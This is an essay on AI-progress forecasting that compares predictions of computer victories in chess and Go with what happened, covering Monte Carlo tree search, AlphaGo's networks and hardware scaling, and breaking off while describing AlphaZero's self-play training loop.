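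With so many people guessing, someone was likely to be right. If 43 people had spread their answers evenly over the years from 1990 to 2020, about four would have come within a year of 1997 by chance. The accurate guesses are also the ones people repeat afterwards. The day before the last game, Traub (1997) wrote in *Deep Blue* that the predictions had been for a machine champion by the late 1990s. That was true of the fitted lines, but not of Hyatt, Marsland or half of the experts in the survey.

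The exact year also depended on a very close match. Kasparov resigned the second game in a position he could have drawn. According to Levy, a rare bug had made Deep Blue play an almost random move just before, and Kasparov assumed the machine would never have allowed a draw. In the last game, Kasparov played two well-known opening moves in the wrong order and lost quickly. If he had drawn the second game and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3. Levy's (1997) review, subtitled *The Meta-Science of Prediction in Computer Chess*, compared past predictions with extrapolations from search speed and from yearly progress. He concluded that Deep Blue belonged in the world's top four with Kasparov, Karpov and Anand, a weaker claim than first place.

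Levy's line also depended on someone paying for exceptional hardware. Many of the best results up to 1985 came from supercomputers and custom machines such as Belle, so the line already included their lead over ordinary computers. It held only because IBM maintained that lead with Deep Blue. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Monty Newborn* (2006), recorded in 2005, Newborn said that PCs were by then probably as good as Deep Blue. Without Deep Blue, Levy's forecast might have been eight or nine years too early.

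Even so, extrapolating from past ratings worked better than expert judgement. Levy's extrapolation, Kurzweil's and the crude one from three milestones all give dates between 1994 and 1999, while the experts' answers ranged from 1992 to never. The agreement among the three extrapolations shows that the result does not depend much on which programs a forecaster includes. But they all use much the same history, so a sudden change in the trend would have made all of them wrong.

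### What Simon and Newell lacked

When Simon and Newell predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, they had no trend in playing strength to extrapolate. Hardly any programs could play a full game, and none had a tournament record. The world chess federation did not adopt Elo ratings until the 1970s. Simon and Newell could not measure how far programs had to go or how fast they were improving, so they based their forecast of ten years only on their confidence in the field.

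By the late 1970s forecasters had all the numbers they needed to predict when a computer would beat the world champion. Programs had played rated opponents for a decade. The rating to beat hardly changed, since Bobby Fischer had reached 2785 in 1972 and Kasparov's later peak was only 66 points higher. Computers were also getting faster at a fairly steady rate, for reasons unrelated to chess.

Forecasts of human-level AI usually lack such measurements. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 predicted dates and found that experts' predictions contradicted each other and were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Both groups most often predicted that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away.

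A forecaster in 1979 could have drawn a line through just two computer chess ratings, 1500 in 1966 and 2000 in 1979. The line rises by 38 points a year and reaches Fischer's rating in 1999, or in about 2002 after correcting for the higher American ratings. That forecast, made 18 years before Deep Blue's victory, would have been within five years of the correct date.

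## The rise of Go programs before and through AlphaGo

Extrapolating from past ratings worked in chess because programmers kept using faster hardware to make their programs stronger, which Go programmers could not do for years at a time. Processors became roughly eight times faster between 2000 and 2006, but the best Go programs gained little from the extra speed. A new search method then took them from middling to strong amateur level in about six years. Progress slowed again before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016.

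### Why chess methods failed

Go players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever surrounds more territory wins. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly, Kocsis and colleagues, 2012) estimates about 200 legal moves per turn, against 37 in chess, and games of around 300 turns, against 57. Even with alpha-beta pruning and perfect move ordering, searching each extra ply in Go takes about 14 times as much computation as the last (the square root of 200), compared with 6 times in chess.

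Judging the positions at the end of a search was a bigger problem. Counting pieces gives a chess program a usable evaluation, but a Go player who is behind in territory often has a better strategic position. A stone played early can also decide a fight hundreds of moves later. The best evaluation functions for Go judged positions about as well as a beginner, so searching deeper helped little.

The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* describes Albert Zobrist's 1968 program, probably the first to play Go, as just able to beat a beginner. Jon Diamond's 1973 program, probably the first to use alpha-beta search, played at about 20 to 25 kyu.

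From 1985 to 2000, Taiwan's Ing Foundation ran a yearly tournament whose winner could play three trainee professionals for an extra prize. Programs won the prizes for 17, 15, 13 and 11 handicap stones between 1991 and 1997. No program won the next prize, for nine stones. Three different programs tried in 1998, 1999 and 2000, and each lost all three games, according to Nick Wedd's list of human–computer games on computer-go.info.

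### Monte Carlo tree search

A program can estimate how good a position is without an evaluation function by playing it out to the end many times, with partly random moves for both sides, and counting the wins. The play in these games is poor, but a position from which Black wins 60% of them is usually better for Black than one from which Black wins 40%.

Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, uses the results to decide which moves to examine next. The program stores a tree of positions, with the number of visits and wins for each, and repeats four steps until its time runs out:

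1. Descent: from the current position, follow the highest-scoring move at each node until reaching the edge of the stored tree.
2. Roll-out: play partly random moves from there to the end of the game.
3. Update: add the result to the record of every position visited on the way down.
4. Growth: add the first new position from the roll-out to the tree.

A good move may lose its first few random games, so a program that always followed the best record could abandon it too early. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári solved this with a method called UCT. It scores each move as

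W/N + C·√(ln T / N),

where N is the number of times the program has tried the move, W is the number of those games it won, T is the number of simulations from that position, and C is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that the program has rarely tried.

Suppose C is 0.5 and the program has run 100 simulations. Move A has won 44 of 80 and move B has won 9 of 20. A scores 0.55 + 0.12 = 0.67 and B scores 0.45 + 0.24 = 0.69, so the program tries B next, even though B has won less often. If B loses, its score drops to 0.66 and the program returns to A. The search therefore spends most of its time on the moves that are doing well and examines those lines most deeply.

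UCT converges on the best move given enough simulations, so extra speed was useful again. Many processors could also share the simulations. In August 2008 the program MoGo, running on 3,200 processor cores, received a nine-stone handicap and beat the 8-dan professional Myungwan Kim. Thompson and colleagues found that spending on Go hardware peaked that year and did not exceed that level until AlphaGo.

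### From eleven handicap stones to four

The table shows some of the programs' best results on Wedd's list. The last column is the human's grade minus the handicap, using the conversion on the same site. A program that wins is probably at about that level or above.

| Date | Program | Opponent | Handicap | Program's result | Opponent's grade less handicap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 1997 | Handtalk | three trainees, about 6 dan | 11 stones | 2–1 | 5–6 kyu |
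| Aug 2008 | MoGo | Myungwan Kim, professional 8 dan | 9 stones | 1–0 | 1 kyu |
| Dec 2008 | Crazy Stone | Kaori Aoba, professional 4 dan | 7 stones | 1–0 | 1 dan |
| Nov 2010 | Zen | Kaori Aoba, professional 4 dan | 6 stones | 1–0 | 2 dan |
| Aug 2011 | Zen | Kozo Hayashi, professional 6 dan | 5 stones | 1–0 | 3–4 dan |
| Mar 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya, professional 9 dan | 4 stones | 1–0 | 5–6 dan |
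| Mar 2015 | DolBaram | Cho Chikun, professional 9 dan | 4 stones | 1–0 | 5–6 dan |

Single games are weak evidence of a program's strength, and these are all wins for the programs. A month after beating Kim with a nine-stone handicap, MoGo lost to him twice with seven stones. Most of the games were exhibitions, and the British Go Association says it is unclear how seriously the professionals took them.

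A human could also learn a program's weaknesses. In 1998 Jean-loup Gailly, a 5-kyu amateur who had studied Handtalk over many games, beat it despite giving it a handicap of at least 17 stones. That result would put Handtalk at about 21 kyu, about 15 grades below its level against the trainees. However, Gailly played the commercial version, which may have been weaker. Wedd considers the problem less serious from 2008 on, because randomness makes Monte Carlo programs harder to trap.

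Ranks on KGS, an online Go server, are based on many more games. *Zen19 is now at 5-dan in Go* (Leitl, 2012) reposts figures from the blogger Chris Ball that show Zen at 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in early 2012. In March 2012 Zen reached 6 dan in games with 15 seconds per move. These ranks agree fairly well with the results of the handicap games.

Progress then slowed for more than three years. In a 2012 poll in the forum discussion *Computers reach 6d on KGS*, 22 of 27 voters expected a program to hold a steady 7 dan within two years, but no program did. *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go*, a 2013 survey by Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud, still described programs as far weaker than the best humans. In 2015, 9-dan professionals still gave the best programs a four-stone handicap, as they had in 2012, and Cho Chikun beat Crazy Stone after giving it three stones. Franz-Josef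 Dickhut, a German amateur champion, beat Crazy Stone 3–1 without a handicap in 2014 and Zen by the same score in October 2015.

### Networks that predict moves

In December 2014 two groups reported a different approach, training neural networks to predict the next move in games between strong players. A neural network is a program that learns by adjusting millions of numbers to fit examples. The network in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014) predicted up to 44% of moves correctly, and the one in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) predicted 55%. The second network beat the older program GNU Go in 97% of games by playing its predicted moves without searching ahead.

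At Facebook, Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu built a similar program, darkforest, described in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (2015). They trained its network to predict the next three moves instead of one. The network was only about two percentage points more accurate than Maddison and colleagues' network, but it won 73% of games against a strong setting of the program Pachi, compared with 11% for the earlier network, a difference of about 530 rating points. Someone tracking only prediction accuracy would have missed most of this progress.

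The first version of darkforest was released on KGS in August 2015 and ranked between 1 kyu and 1 dan. Later versions reached 2 and then 3 dan without any search. Adding Monte Carlo tree search on 44 graphics chips brought darkforest to a steady 5 dan by January 2016. That month Zen19X, an experimental version of Zen that reportedly used neural networks, briefly reached 7 dan. It ran on a single two-processor server, so its improvement did not come from a huge computer. After watching Zen19X, Uberdude, a 4-dan amateur on the forum, thought four stones would be too large a handicap for Zen's February game against an 8-dan professional. Zen won that game with four stones.

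### How AlphaGo chose its moves

DeepMind had already gone much further. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo's two main networks. The policy network gives each legal move a probability, and the value network estimates who will win from a given position.

DeepMind first trained the policy network on about 28 million positions from KGS games by strong players, until it predicted 57% of their moves. A copy then played more than a million games against earlier versions of itself, and each result made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. After this training, the copy won over 80% of its games against the original.

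The value network learned from the stronger copy's games. When DeepMind trained it on whole human games, it memorised the results instead of learning to judge positions, because neighbouring positions in a game are nearly identical and share the same result. So DeepMind generated 30 million new games and used one position from each.

AlphaGo's search follows the four steps of Monte Carlo tree search, with two changes. During the descent, the bonus for a move is

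c·P·√T / (1 + N),

where P is the probability from the policy network and c is a constant. AlphaGo therefore looks first at moves that a strong human might play, and it rarely examines the rest. At the edge of the tree, it averages the value network's estimate with the result of one fast roll-out. When time runs out, it plays the move it has tried most often.

Silver and colleagues also tested versions with parts removed, on a rating scale where about 230 points equal one amateur grade.

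| Program, on a single machine | Rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo with both networks and roll-outs | 2890 |
| without the value network | 2416 |
| without roll-outs | 2177 |
| without the policy network | 2077 |
| policy network only, no search | 1517 |
| roll-outs only, neither network | 1457 |
| Crazy Stone | 1929 |
| Zen | 1888 |

Without either network, AlphaGo was weaker than existing programs. With a policy network and roll-outs, an approach other programmers could have copied from 2014 publications, it was 487 points ahead of Crazy Stone. The value network, which was new, added another 474 points. This split is rough because the parts depend on each other.

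### Fan Hui, Lee Sedol and Ke Jie

In October 2015, the same month that Dickhut beat Zen, AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional. AlphaGo won the formal match 5–0, the first time a program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap. It also won three of five faster, informal games. DeepMind kept the result secret until 27 January 2016.

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1. The day before the first game, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage put Lee's rating at about 3500, on a scale where the October version of AlphaGo was rated 3140. The program must therefore have gained several hundred points in five months through both longer thinking time and further development.

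At the turn of 2017, a new version of AlphaGo won all 60 of its fast online games against top professionals, and in May it beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0. Other programs were also beating professionals within about a year of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. Zen lost a match without a handicap to Cho Chikun 2–1 in 2016, but in March 2017 both Zen and the Chinese program Fine Art beat Ichiriki Ryo, a 7-dan professional.

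### What the hardware contributed

Silver and colleagues ran the same design on machines of different sizes, with two seconds per move.

| Graphics chips | Ordinary processors | Rating | Gain per doubling of graphics chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 2181 | – |
| 2 | 48 | 2738 | 557 |
| 4 | 48 | 2850 | 112 |
| 8 | 48 | 2890 | 40 |
| 64 | 428 | 2937 | 16 |
| 112 | 764 | 3079 | 176 |
| 176 | 1,202 | 3140 | 94 |
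| 280 | 1,920 | 3168 | 42 |

The gains are uneven, partly because the larger versions also differed in how many searches they ran in parallel. The largest version scored 53% against the next largest, but they played so few games that its true score could have been anywhere from 39% to 67%.

*AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) argues that AlphaGo's leap was smaller than it looked. Hardware alone moved one design from amateur to professional level. With one graphics chip, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and perhaps no stronger than Zen19X. The version that played Fan Hui had 176 graphics chips, while Crazy Stone ran on 32 processors and no graphics chips. Brundage added that if DeepMind had started 10 or 20 years later, the same design might have gone from amateur to superhuman in one step, because much more computing power would have been available.

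This argument relies heavily on the version with one graphics chip. The version that played Fan Hui was rated 1,211 points above Crazy Stone. Going from one chip to 176 accounts for 959 of those points (79%), but going from two chips to 176 accounts for only 402 (33%). The single chip was probably a bottleneck, since it had to evaluate positions for 40 parallel searches. With two chips, which a hobbyist could have bought, AlphaGo was about 800 points stronger than Crazy Stone, or three and a half amateur grades.

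Darkforest is further evidence that a large part of AlphaGo's lead came from its software and training. It used 44 graphics chips but had no value network, and it reached 5 dan on KGS, a rank below Crazy Stone's 6 dan and short of professional play.

Brundage also wanted to adjust for data and effort. Data explains little of the lead over darkforest, because Tian and Zhu had access to the same KGS games. Effort explains more, because DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project and Facebook had one or two. DeepMind also trained the networks on 50 graphics chips for about 29 days, while Tian and Zhu typically used four chips for two weeks, a 26-fold difference in chip-days. These resources explain why DeepMind found and trained a better design first, but they do not make its program any weaker.

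The gains from extra hardware did help to predict the next match. Brundage extended the trend from two seconds per move to about five minutes, roughly the pace of the Lee Sedol match, and got a rating near Lee's. The table supports this estimate, since AlphaGo gained about 180 points for each tenfold increase in chips between eight and 280. At that rate, thinking 150 times as long would raise its rating by about 390 points, from 3140 to 3530. Brundage warned that the gains might shrink at higher levels.

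The average from Thompson and colleagues, 246 points per tenfold increase in computing power, is similar but less useful for judging AlphaGo. Their 104 Go results typically fall about 400 points from the fitted line, which is more than the predicted gain from a tenfold increase. As in chess, the slope also includes gains from software that improved at the same time. The average predicts a gain of 222 points from an eightfold increase in speed, yet computer-go.info reports that the faster processors of 2000 to 2006 had little effect. The benefit of more computing power depended on the search method, so a forecaster in 2005 could not have learned it from earlier results.

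### How far AlphaGo was above the trend

How AlphaGo compares with the earlier trend depends on which years define that trend. Between Handtalk's result in 1997 and Zen's win over Takemiya in 2012, programs rose ten grades in just over 14 years, or 0.7 a year. At that pace they would have reached about 8.3 dan by March 2016. Lee Sedol counts as 9 dan on this scale, so a program equal to Lee would have been one year ahead of the trend. If AlphaGo's 4–1 score means it was one stone stronger than Lee, it was about two and a half years ahead.

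From MoGo's win in 2008 to Zen's in 2012, Go programs improved at twice their long-run pace. Extending that four-year trend gives 9 dan in mid-2014, almost two years before AlphaGo. But the best programs hardly improved over the next three years. Then, in the year from March 2015, the best program's strength jumped by three and a half to four and a half stones, equal to five to six years of progress at the long-run pace.

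AlphaGo was therefore much stronger than the previous year's programs but only slightly above the long-run trend. Brundage similarly thought it might have arrived a few years early, and argued that forecasters should have allowed for a well-funded team entering the field. All these figures depend on the assumption that one stone represents the same amount of progress at every level.

### Thirty years or more to cross the human range

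AI Impacts estimates that Go programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman level, from some time before 1987 to 2017. The starting date is uncertain because early programs rarely played in human tournaments, and the ratings from that period are partly guesses by a Go programmer. If Diamond's program played at 20 to 25 kyu in 1973, programs were already above beginner level by then, and going from beginner to superhuman level took at least 44 years, close to the 49 years it took in chess.

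Go programs moved through the last part of the range of human skill much faster than chess programs did. They took 19 months to go from first beating a professional without a handicap to beating the top-ranked player. In chess, the comparable period was 18 years, from Hitech's match win over a grandmaster in 1988 to Kramnik's defeat in 2006, or nine years if it ends with Deep Blue's victory.

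## Forecasts of when a computer would beat the best Go players

In January 2016, three months after AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, Google wrote in *AlphaGo* (2016) that experts had expected a computer to need at least another ten years to beat a top professional. In Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, Toby Manning, who refereed the match, described a similar feeling among Go players. But Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion on Go, and thought the talk of a ten-year wait came from a few selected remarks. Forecasts from before October 2015 ranged from 2015 to the end of the century.

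### Judgements

In July 1997, two months after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go. The article treated Go as a test of general intelligence and said that a computer Go champion would be a sign of AI becoming "as good as the real thing" (quoted in Tech Insider, 2016). Anyone who believed that had good reason to predict a very distant date. David Levy, who had won the chess bets, repeatedly said that it would take until about 2035.

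Players on the Foresight Exchange, an online betting game, made a better forecast. In August 1997, *Computers and games* (Finney, 1997) reported that they put the chance of a computer Go champion before 2020 at about 60%. Finney took this to mean that a computer champion was unlikely soon. Forecasters often grade such probabilities with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). The 60% forecast scores 0.16, where 0 is perfect and always saying 50% scores 0.25.

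Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, came closest to the right year. In 2007 he thought a machine would need about ten years, according to a *Wired* article excerpted in *The Mystery of Go* (2014). That points to 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie. But Hsu expected the winning program to use alpha-beta search, as chess programs did, and wrote that Monte Carlo techniques "won't play a significant role". AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search. Because Hsu was wrong about the method, his accurate date is weak evidence that anyone could have foreseen the result.

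Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, told *Wired* in 2014 that a machine would win without a handicap in "maybe ten years", though he said he didn't like to make predictions. *Wired*'s reporter thought even that might be too optimistic. AlphaGo did it the following year. When a blog reposted parts of the article, a commenter, Alex Lamb, asked whether anyone had tried combining deep neural networks with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own games. Lamb predicted that this would not match the best Go programs. AlphaGo essentially combined those two methods with tree search.

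Other specialists were more optimistic. In early 2015 Brundage asked Michael Bowling, whose team had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, how long superhuman Go would take. Bowling said five years at most. By then two groups had published neural networks that predicted strong players' moves, which gave him evidence that Coulom had lacked in spring 2014. Around the same time, according to the game developer Alex Champandard, a gathering of game-AI experts agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress. Brundage published both reports only after AlphaGo's first victory, when there was more reason to recall optimistic remarks than pessimistic ones.

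In IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*, which appeared before AlphaGo, Jonathan Schaeffer said that ten years earlier he had not expected a computer to beat Go's grandmasters in his lifetime, but now thought it could plausibly happen soon. After AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, he thought it could beat the very best players within a year or two, but said he would bet on Lee Sedol in their March match. Schaeffer was reasoning from chess, where the Deep Blue team's machines started beating grandmasters regularly in 1989 but took eight more years to beat the world champion. AlphaGo beat Lee five months after it beat Fan Hui.

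### Extrapolations

In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, extrapolated the trend in programs' playing strength and predicted that they would pass the best humans in four years. Brundage reports this forecast and counts it as one year off, but does not say which programs or years Yamashita used. He links to a document called "Supercomputer Go" in the American Go Association's library. It is probably Peter Shotwell's history of computer Go, because American Go E-Journal's *Shotwell Updates Computer Coverage, Challenges Kissinger* (2011) announced a new edition of that history in October 2011 that included interviews with leading programmers.

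In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used much the same trend to forecast a date nine years later. He noted that Zen had reached 6 dan in fast games by 2012 and that programs were gaining about one dan a year. At that rate, he wrote, they might beat the world champion in about a decade.

Bostrom's forecast of a decade at one dan a year implies a gap of ten grades between Zen and the best players. He may have counted each professional grade as a full grade on the amateur scale, which would put professional 9 dan nine grades above amateur 6 dan. But on the computer-go.info scale, professional 9 dan equals amateur 9 dan, so Zen was only three grades short. At one dan a year, it would have closed that gap in 2015.

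Bob Hearn, a computer scientist, extrapolated from hardware progress instead. In August 2008, MoGo beat Myungwan Kim with a nine-stone handicap, and Kim thought that he would have had a hard game even at eight. One of MoGo's programmers mentioned that with twice the computing power, the program won 63% of games against its former self. Hearn's *How long until a computer beats a pro* counted that gain as half a stone, so one stone needed four times the computing power, or about four years of hardware progress. At that rate, closing an eight-stone gap would take 32 years, until 2040.

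Hearn found this surprisingly long, since ten years seemed intuitively reasonable to him. He suggested that better software might shorten it by a decade, but software mattered far more than that. Between MoGo's win and Zen's four-stone win over Masaki Takemiya in March 2012, programs rose by five or six grades, while Hearn's rule implied a rise of less than one. Zen also ran on a few linked PCs, while MoGo had used a supercomputer.

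The table compares each forecast with March 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Using AI Impacts' date of 2017 instead would change each error by a year.

| Made | Forecaster | Method | Predicted date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| after 1994 | Levy | difficulty of extracting expert knowledge | about 2035 | 19 years late |
| 1997 | Hut | judgement | about 2097 | 81 late |
| 1997 | Foresight Exchange players | betting odds | 60% chance before 2020 | favoured the right outcome |
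| 2007 | Hsu | judgement | about 2017 | 1 late |
| 2008 | Hearn | stones gained per doubling of hardware | 2040 | 24 late |
| 2011 | Yamashita | trend in playing strength | 2015 | 1 early |
| 2014 | Bostrom | one dan a year | about 2024 | 8 late |
| 2014 | Coulom | judgement | about 2024 | 8 late |
| 2015 | Bowling | judgement | by 2020 | correct |

Coulom's error is nine years if the target is AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui, which is closer to what *Wired* asked him.

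Extrapolations consistently beat judgements in chess but not in Go. Yamashita's trend line did well because it followed playing strength, which reflects better software as well as faster computers. Hearn left out software improvements, and Bostrom seems to have misjudged how far programs were from the best players.

### A show of hands in 2012

In June 2012 the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society of computer scientists, held a meeting for the centenary of Alan Turing's birth. It expected 33 winners of the Turing Award, the field's highest prize, to attend. A panel moderator asked the audience how long computers would take to beat the best Go players. He counted down in steps of ten years, and people raised their hands. When he reached "less than 10 years", one man stood up and the rest of the audience laughed. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than four years later.

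The vote is weak evidence of what these computer scientists believed, though it looks like a striking failure by some of the world's best. The moderator did not make clear whether "90 years" meant within 90 years or about 90 years. A person who expected a win in eight years could reasonably have raised a hand at "10 years" and lowered it at "less than 10". Starting with the largest number probably also pushed the answers up. Many people never raised a hand, perhaps because they had no opinion.

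Ken Thompson had also influenced the audience. The moderator asked him first, and he recalled a similar poll at a computer chess championship around 1980, where everyone else had been far too optimistic about when a computer would beat the world champion. He then gave a very pessimistic view of Go. Anyone who then named an early date was publicly disagreeing with a computer chess pioneer who had just warned against optimism.

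The man who stood up cited progress in analysing facial expressions and similar work as his reasons, and did not mention the strength of Go programs. Neural networks for recognising images did become a basis for AlphaGo, so his reasoning may have been sound, but he could also have been lucky.

### What Go players expected

People who played against the programs every week expected much faster progress, at least over the next year or two. After Zen reached 5 dan on the Go server KGS, a forum poll in *Computers reach 5d on KGS* (2011) asked when a program would hold a steady 6 dan. Of 30 voters, 19 said within a year. Zen got there about nine months later, in March 2012, but only in fast games. The user who started the discussion, yoyoma, estimated that programs were about one grade weaker in slower games.

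In the next poll, in March 2012, most voters extended the same trend and expected a steady 7 dan within two years, but no program reached that rank even briefly until January 2016. One participant in that discussion, *Computers reach 6d on KGS*, calculated that the slower version of Zen would be 7 dan by September 2012. Another wrote that even two years would be "a major slowdown in progress". The six-month extrapolation was off by more than three years, while Yamashita's four-year extrapolation was off by one year.

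The same players were much less confident about professional strength. Althofer started a discussion with *Provocative Question* in 2012, after the Takemiya games. One player guessed that a program would first beat a professional on equal terms in about ten years. Another thought a top player would probably never lose to a program while taking a handicap. Althofer recalled that several programmers had recently expected Monte Carlo tree search to reach its limit soon, and said he had believed them until Zen's latest wins.

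One sceptic in that discussion correctly argued that reaching a solid professional level would take a new approach, because nobody had found a good way to evaluate positions. Progress did then slow down, and AlphaGo's value network supplied the missing evaluation. In chess, Robert Hyatt and Schaeffer had also pointed to real weaknesses, but Deep Blue won with most of them unfixed, whereas Go programmers had to fix theirs. The sceptic knew what was missing, but this gave him no way to tell that DeepMind would supply it within four years.

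In 1997 Darren Cook asked Go programmers and others when a program would reach 1 dan. John Tromp, a researcher who was then 1 kyu, thought the answers were too optimistic. According to computer-go.info, he offered to bet $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011, and Cook accepted. Tromp beat the program Many Faces of Go 4–0 at the end of 2010, but lost a new match 3–1 to Zen in January 2012, as *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) recounts. Zen was already stronger than Many Faces of Go in 2010, but yoyoma thought its hardware was too expensive for the terms of the bet, so Tromp may have won only because of those terms.

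### Four or five stones at one stone a year

Extrapolating from the progress of Go programs seems to give the right date. In mid-2012, Zen was a 5-dan program on KGS, and the best players were four to five stones stronger than Zen. Programs were gaining about one stone a year, so they would catch up between mid-2016 and mid-2017. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 and Ke Jie in May 2017.

However, this calculation dates from after AlphaGo's victory, when anyone choosing the numbers already knew the answer. A forecaster in 2012 could have defended several other rates of improvement. Zen had risen from 1 dan to 5 dan on KGS in three years, or 1.3 grades a year. The handicap games since 1997 showed a gain of only 0.7 grades a year.

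The forecast also depends on its starting date. By mid-2014, programs had stopped improving against professionals. In both 2013 and 2014, Crazy Stone and Zen each played a 9-dan professional, taking a four-stone handicap. Crazy Stone won both times and Zen lost both times. A forecaster then would have had to assume that the gap was still four to five stones and that the average rate of improvement was lower than it had looked two years before. The table gives the forecasts from both dates.

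| Basis for the rate | Rate in 2012, stones a year | Forecast from mid-2012 | Rate in 2014, stones a year | Forecast from mid-2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGS ranks since 2009 | 1.3 | 2015–2016 | 0.8 | 2019–2020 |
| fixed at one stone a year | 1 | 2016–2017 | 1 | 2018–2019 |
| handicap games since 1997 | 0.7 | 2018–2019 | 0.6 | 2021–2022 |
| the previous two years only | 1 | 2016–2017 | 0 | never |

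Adding two more years of data made every forecast worse. The forecasts from 2012 are within three years of the actual date. Those from 2014 are two to six years too late, except the last, which gives no date. The 2014 forecasts that do give a date are still earlier than the dates Coulom and Bostrom gave that year.

By 2015 the forecast date would have moved later again. That May, the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (2015) still rated Go programs at only amateur 5 or 6 dan on a poster for a public match. *Martin's Computer Go Adventures* (Martin, 2015) describes an event that year where Zen received a four-stone handicap against professionals and won only one of its four games. By then, DeepMind's unpublished results were the best evidence about when a program would beat the best players, but only DeepMind had access to them.

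The size of the gap is also uncertain. In a comment on the 2012 article about Tromp's bet, Uberdude, the 4-dan amateur, wrote that Zen's KGS rank of 5 dan was worth about 3 dan in European tournaments. The British Go Association, however, considers the KGS scale only slightly weaker than the European one. If Uberdude was right and the European grades are the better guide, the gap in 2012 was six to seven stones, and a gain of one stone a year would have closed it in 2018 or 2019.

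The successful version of the calculation also depends on two errors cancelling. Programs barely improved for three years, when the trend line implied a gain of three stones, and then AlphaGo made up the difference in one step. Brundage granted that repeating Yamashita's extrapolation in early 2015 would probably have given a later date, though he doubted it would have been ten years away. His advice to allow for a well-funded team is sound, but nobody outside DeepMind knew how large its effort was or when it would produce results.

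### Levy's two forecasts

Levy forecast both games by different methods. For chess he fitted a line to programs' results against people, and by his own account it pointed to 1997. For Go he argued in his HuffPost UK article in early 2016 that a program cannot search far ahead, because Go has 361 possible first moves against 20 in chess. He added that strong players cannot explain why one move or position is better than another. They talk about "better shape", which other experts understand but programmers cannot turn into rules. Levy concluded that programmers who couldn't extract this knowledge would make slow progress, and he forecast 2035.

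The argument holds only if programs cannot learn what experts know without an explanation. AlphaGo's networks learned from game records, so nobody had to define good shape. Ten years earlier, Monte Carlo tree search had already made programs much stronger with little expert knowledge. Levy himself instead blamed his error on not having allowed for DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis deciding to work on Go. His earlier Go forecast, that no program would win a match against a professional by 1994, was correct.

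One success and one failure cannot show that extrapolation is the better method, because the games also differed. Chess programs improved fairly steadily for decades, while Go programs did not. Levy may have extrapolated in chess only because progress there was steady enough to fit a line to.

The Ing Foundation's yearly prizes can be used to test roughly what a straight-line extrapolation would have predicted for Go. Programs won prizes at 17 stones in 1991 and 11 stones in 1997, a gain of one stone a year. The 1997 winner, Handtalk, was about 13½ grades below professional 9 dan, so at that rate programs would have reached the top players in 2011. No program won the nine-stone prize in the next three years, so a forecaster in 2000 would have calculated a slower rate and predicted about 2021. Both dates are within five years of AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol in 2016. Levy could have made a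 much better forecast this way, but he would have had to assume the trend would hold across a tenfold range of skill that few programs had begun to cover, and his predicted date would have moved ten years later between 1997 and 2000.

It is fairer to compare the two methods within chess alone, where Levy used both. His trend line was far more accurate than his 2014 survey answer.

In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018), Brundage found that he had done best when he knew the subject well and could extend a trend, and worse when he had relied on a few enthusiastic experts or a sense that a field was "hot". All three of his forecasts of average scores on Atari video games came true, but his forecasts of major progress in speech recognition and in reusing skills across tasks did not. His overall Brier score was 0.22, slightly better than he would have scored by always saying 50%.

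Even the successful Atari forecasts depended on how much hardware someone was willing to use. Brundage extended the trend by eye and predicted a best median score between 400% and 500% of a professional tester's. The best system reached 434%, but it used far more computing power than earlier ones. The best score he knew of from a system with resources similar to those used in 2016 was 223%.

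## Training experiments with programs that learn by self-play

To forecast how well a program that learns will perform, as Brundage did for the Atari games, one has to guess how much computing power someone will use to train it. Chess programs like Deep Blue used nearly all their computing power during play, while AlphaGo's successors also use a great deal beforehand, in games against themselves. Researchers have trained small versions of these self-play programs on simpler games to measure how playing strength depends on the computing power used in training.

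### The training loop

DeepMind published two self-taught programs in late 2017. AlphaGo Zero learned Go, and AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by nearly the same method. Each program has the rules of the game and a neural network that starts with random settings. For any position, the network gives a probability p for each move and a value v, its estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. As Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) explain in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, AlphaZero then repeats four steps:

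1. Search: in each position of a game against itself, run 800 simulations of Monte Carlo tree search. The network's probabilities guide which moves to examine, and its values replace AlphaGo's roll-outs.
2. Play: pick a move at random, in proportion to how often the search tried it, and continue until the game ends.
3. Record: for every position, store the share π of simulations that went to each move, and the final result z.
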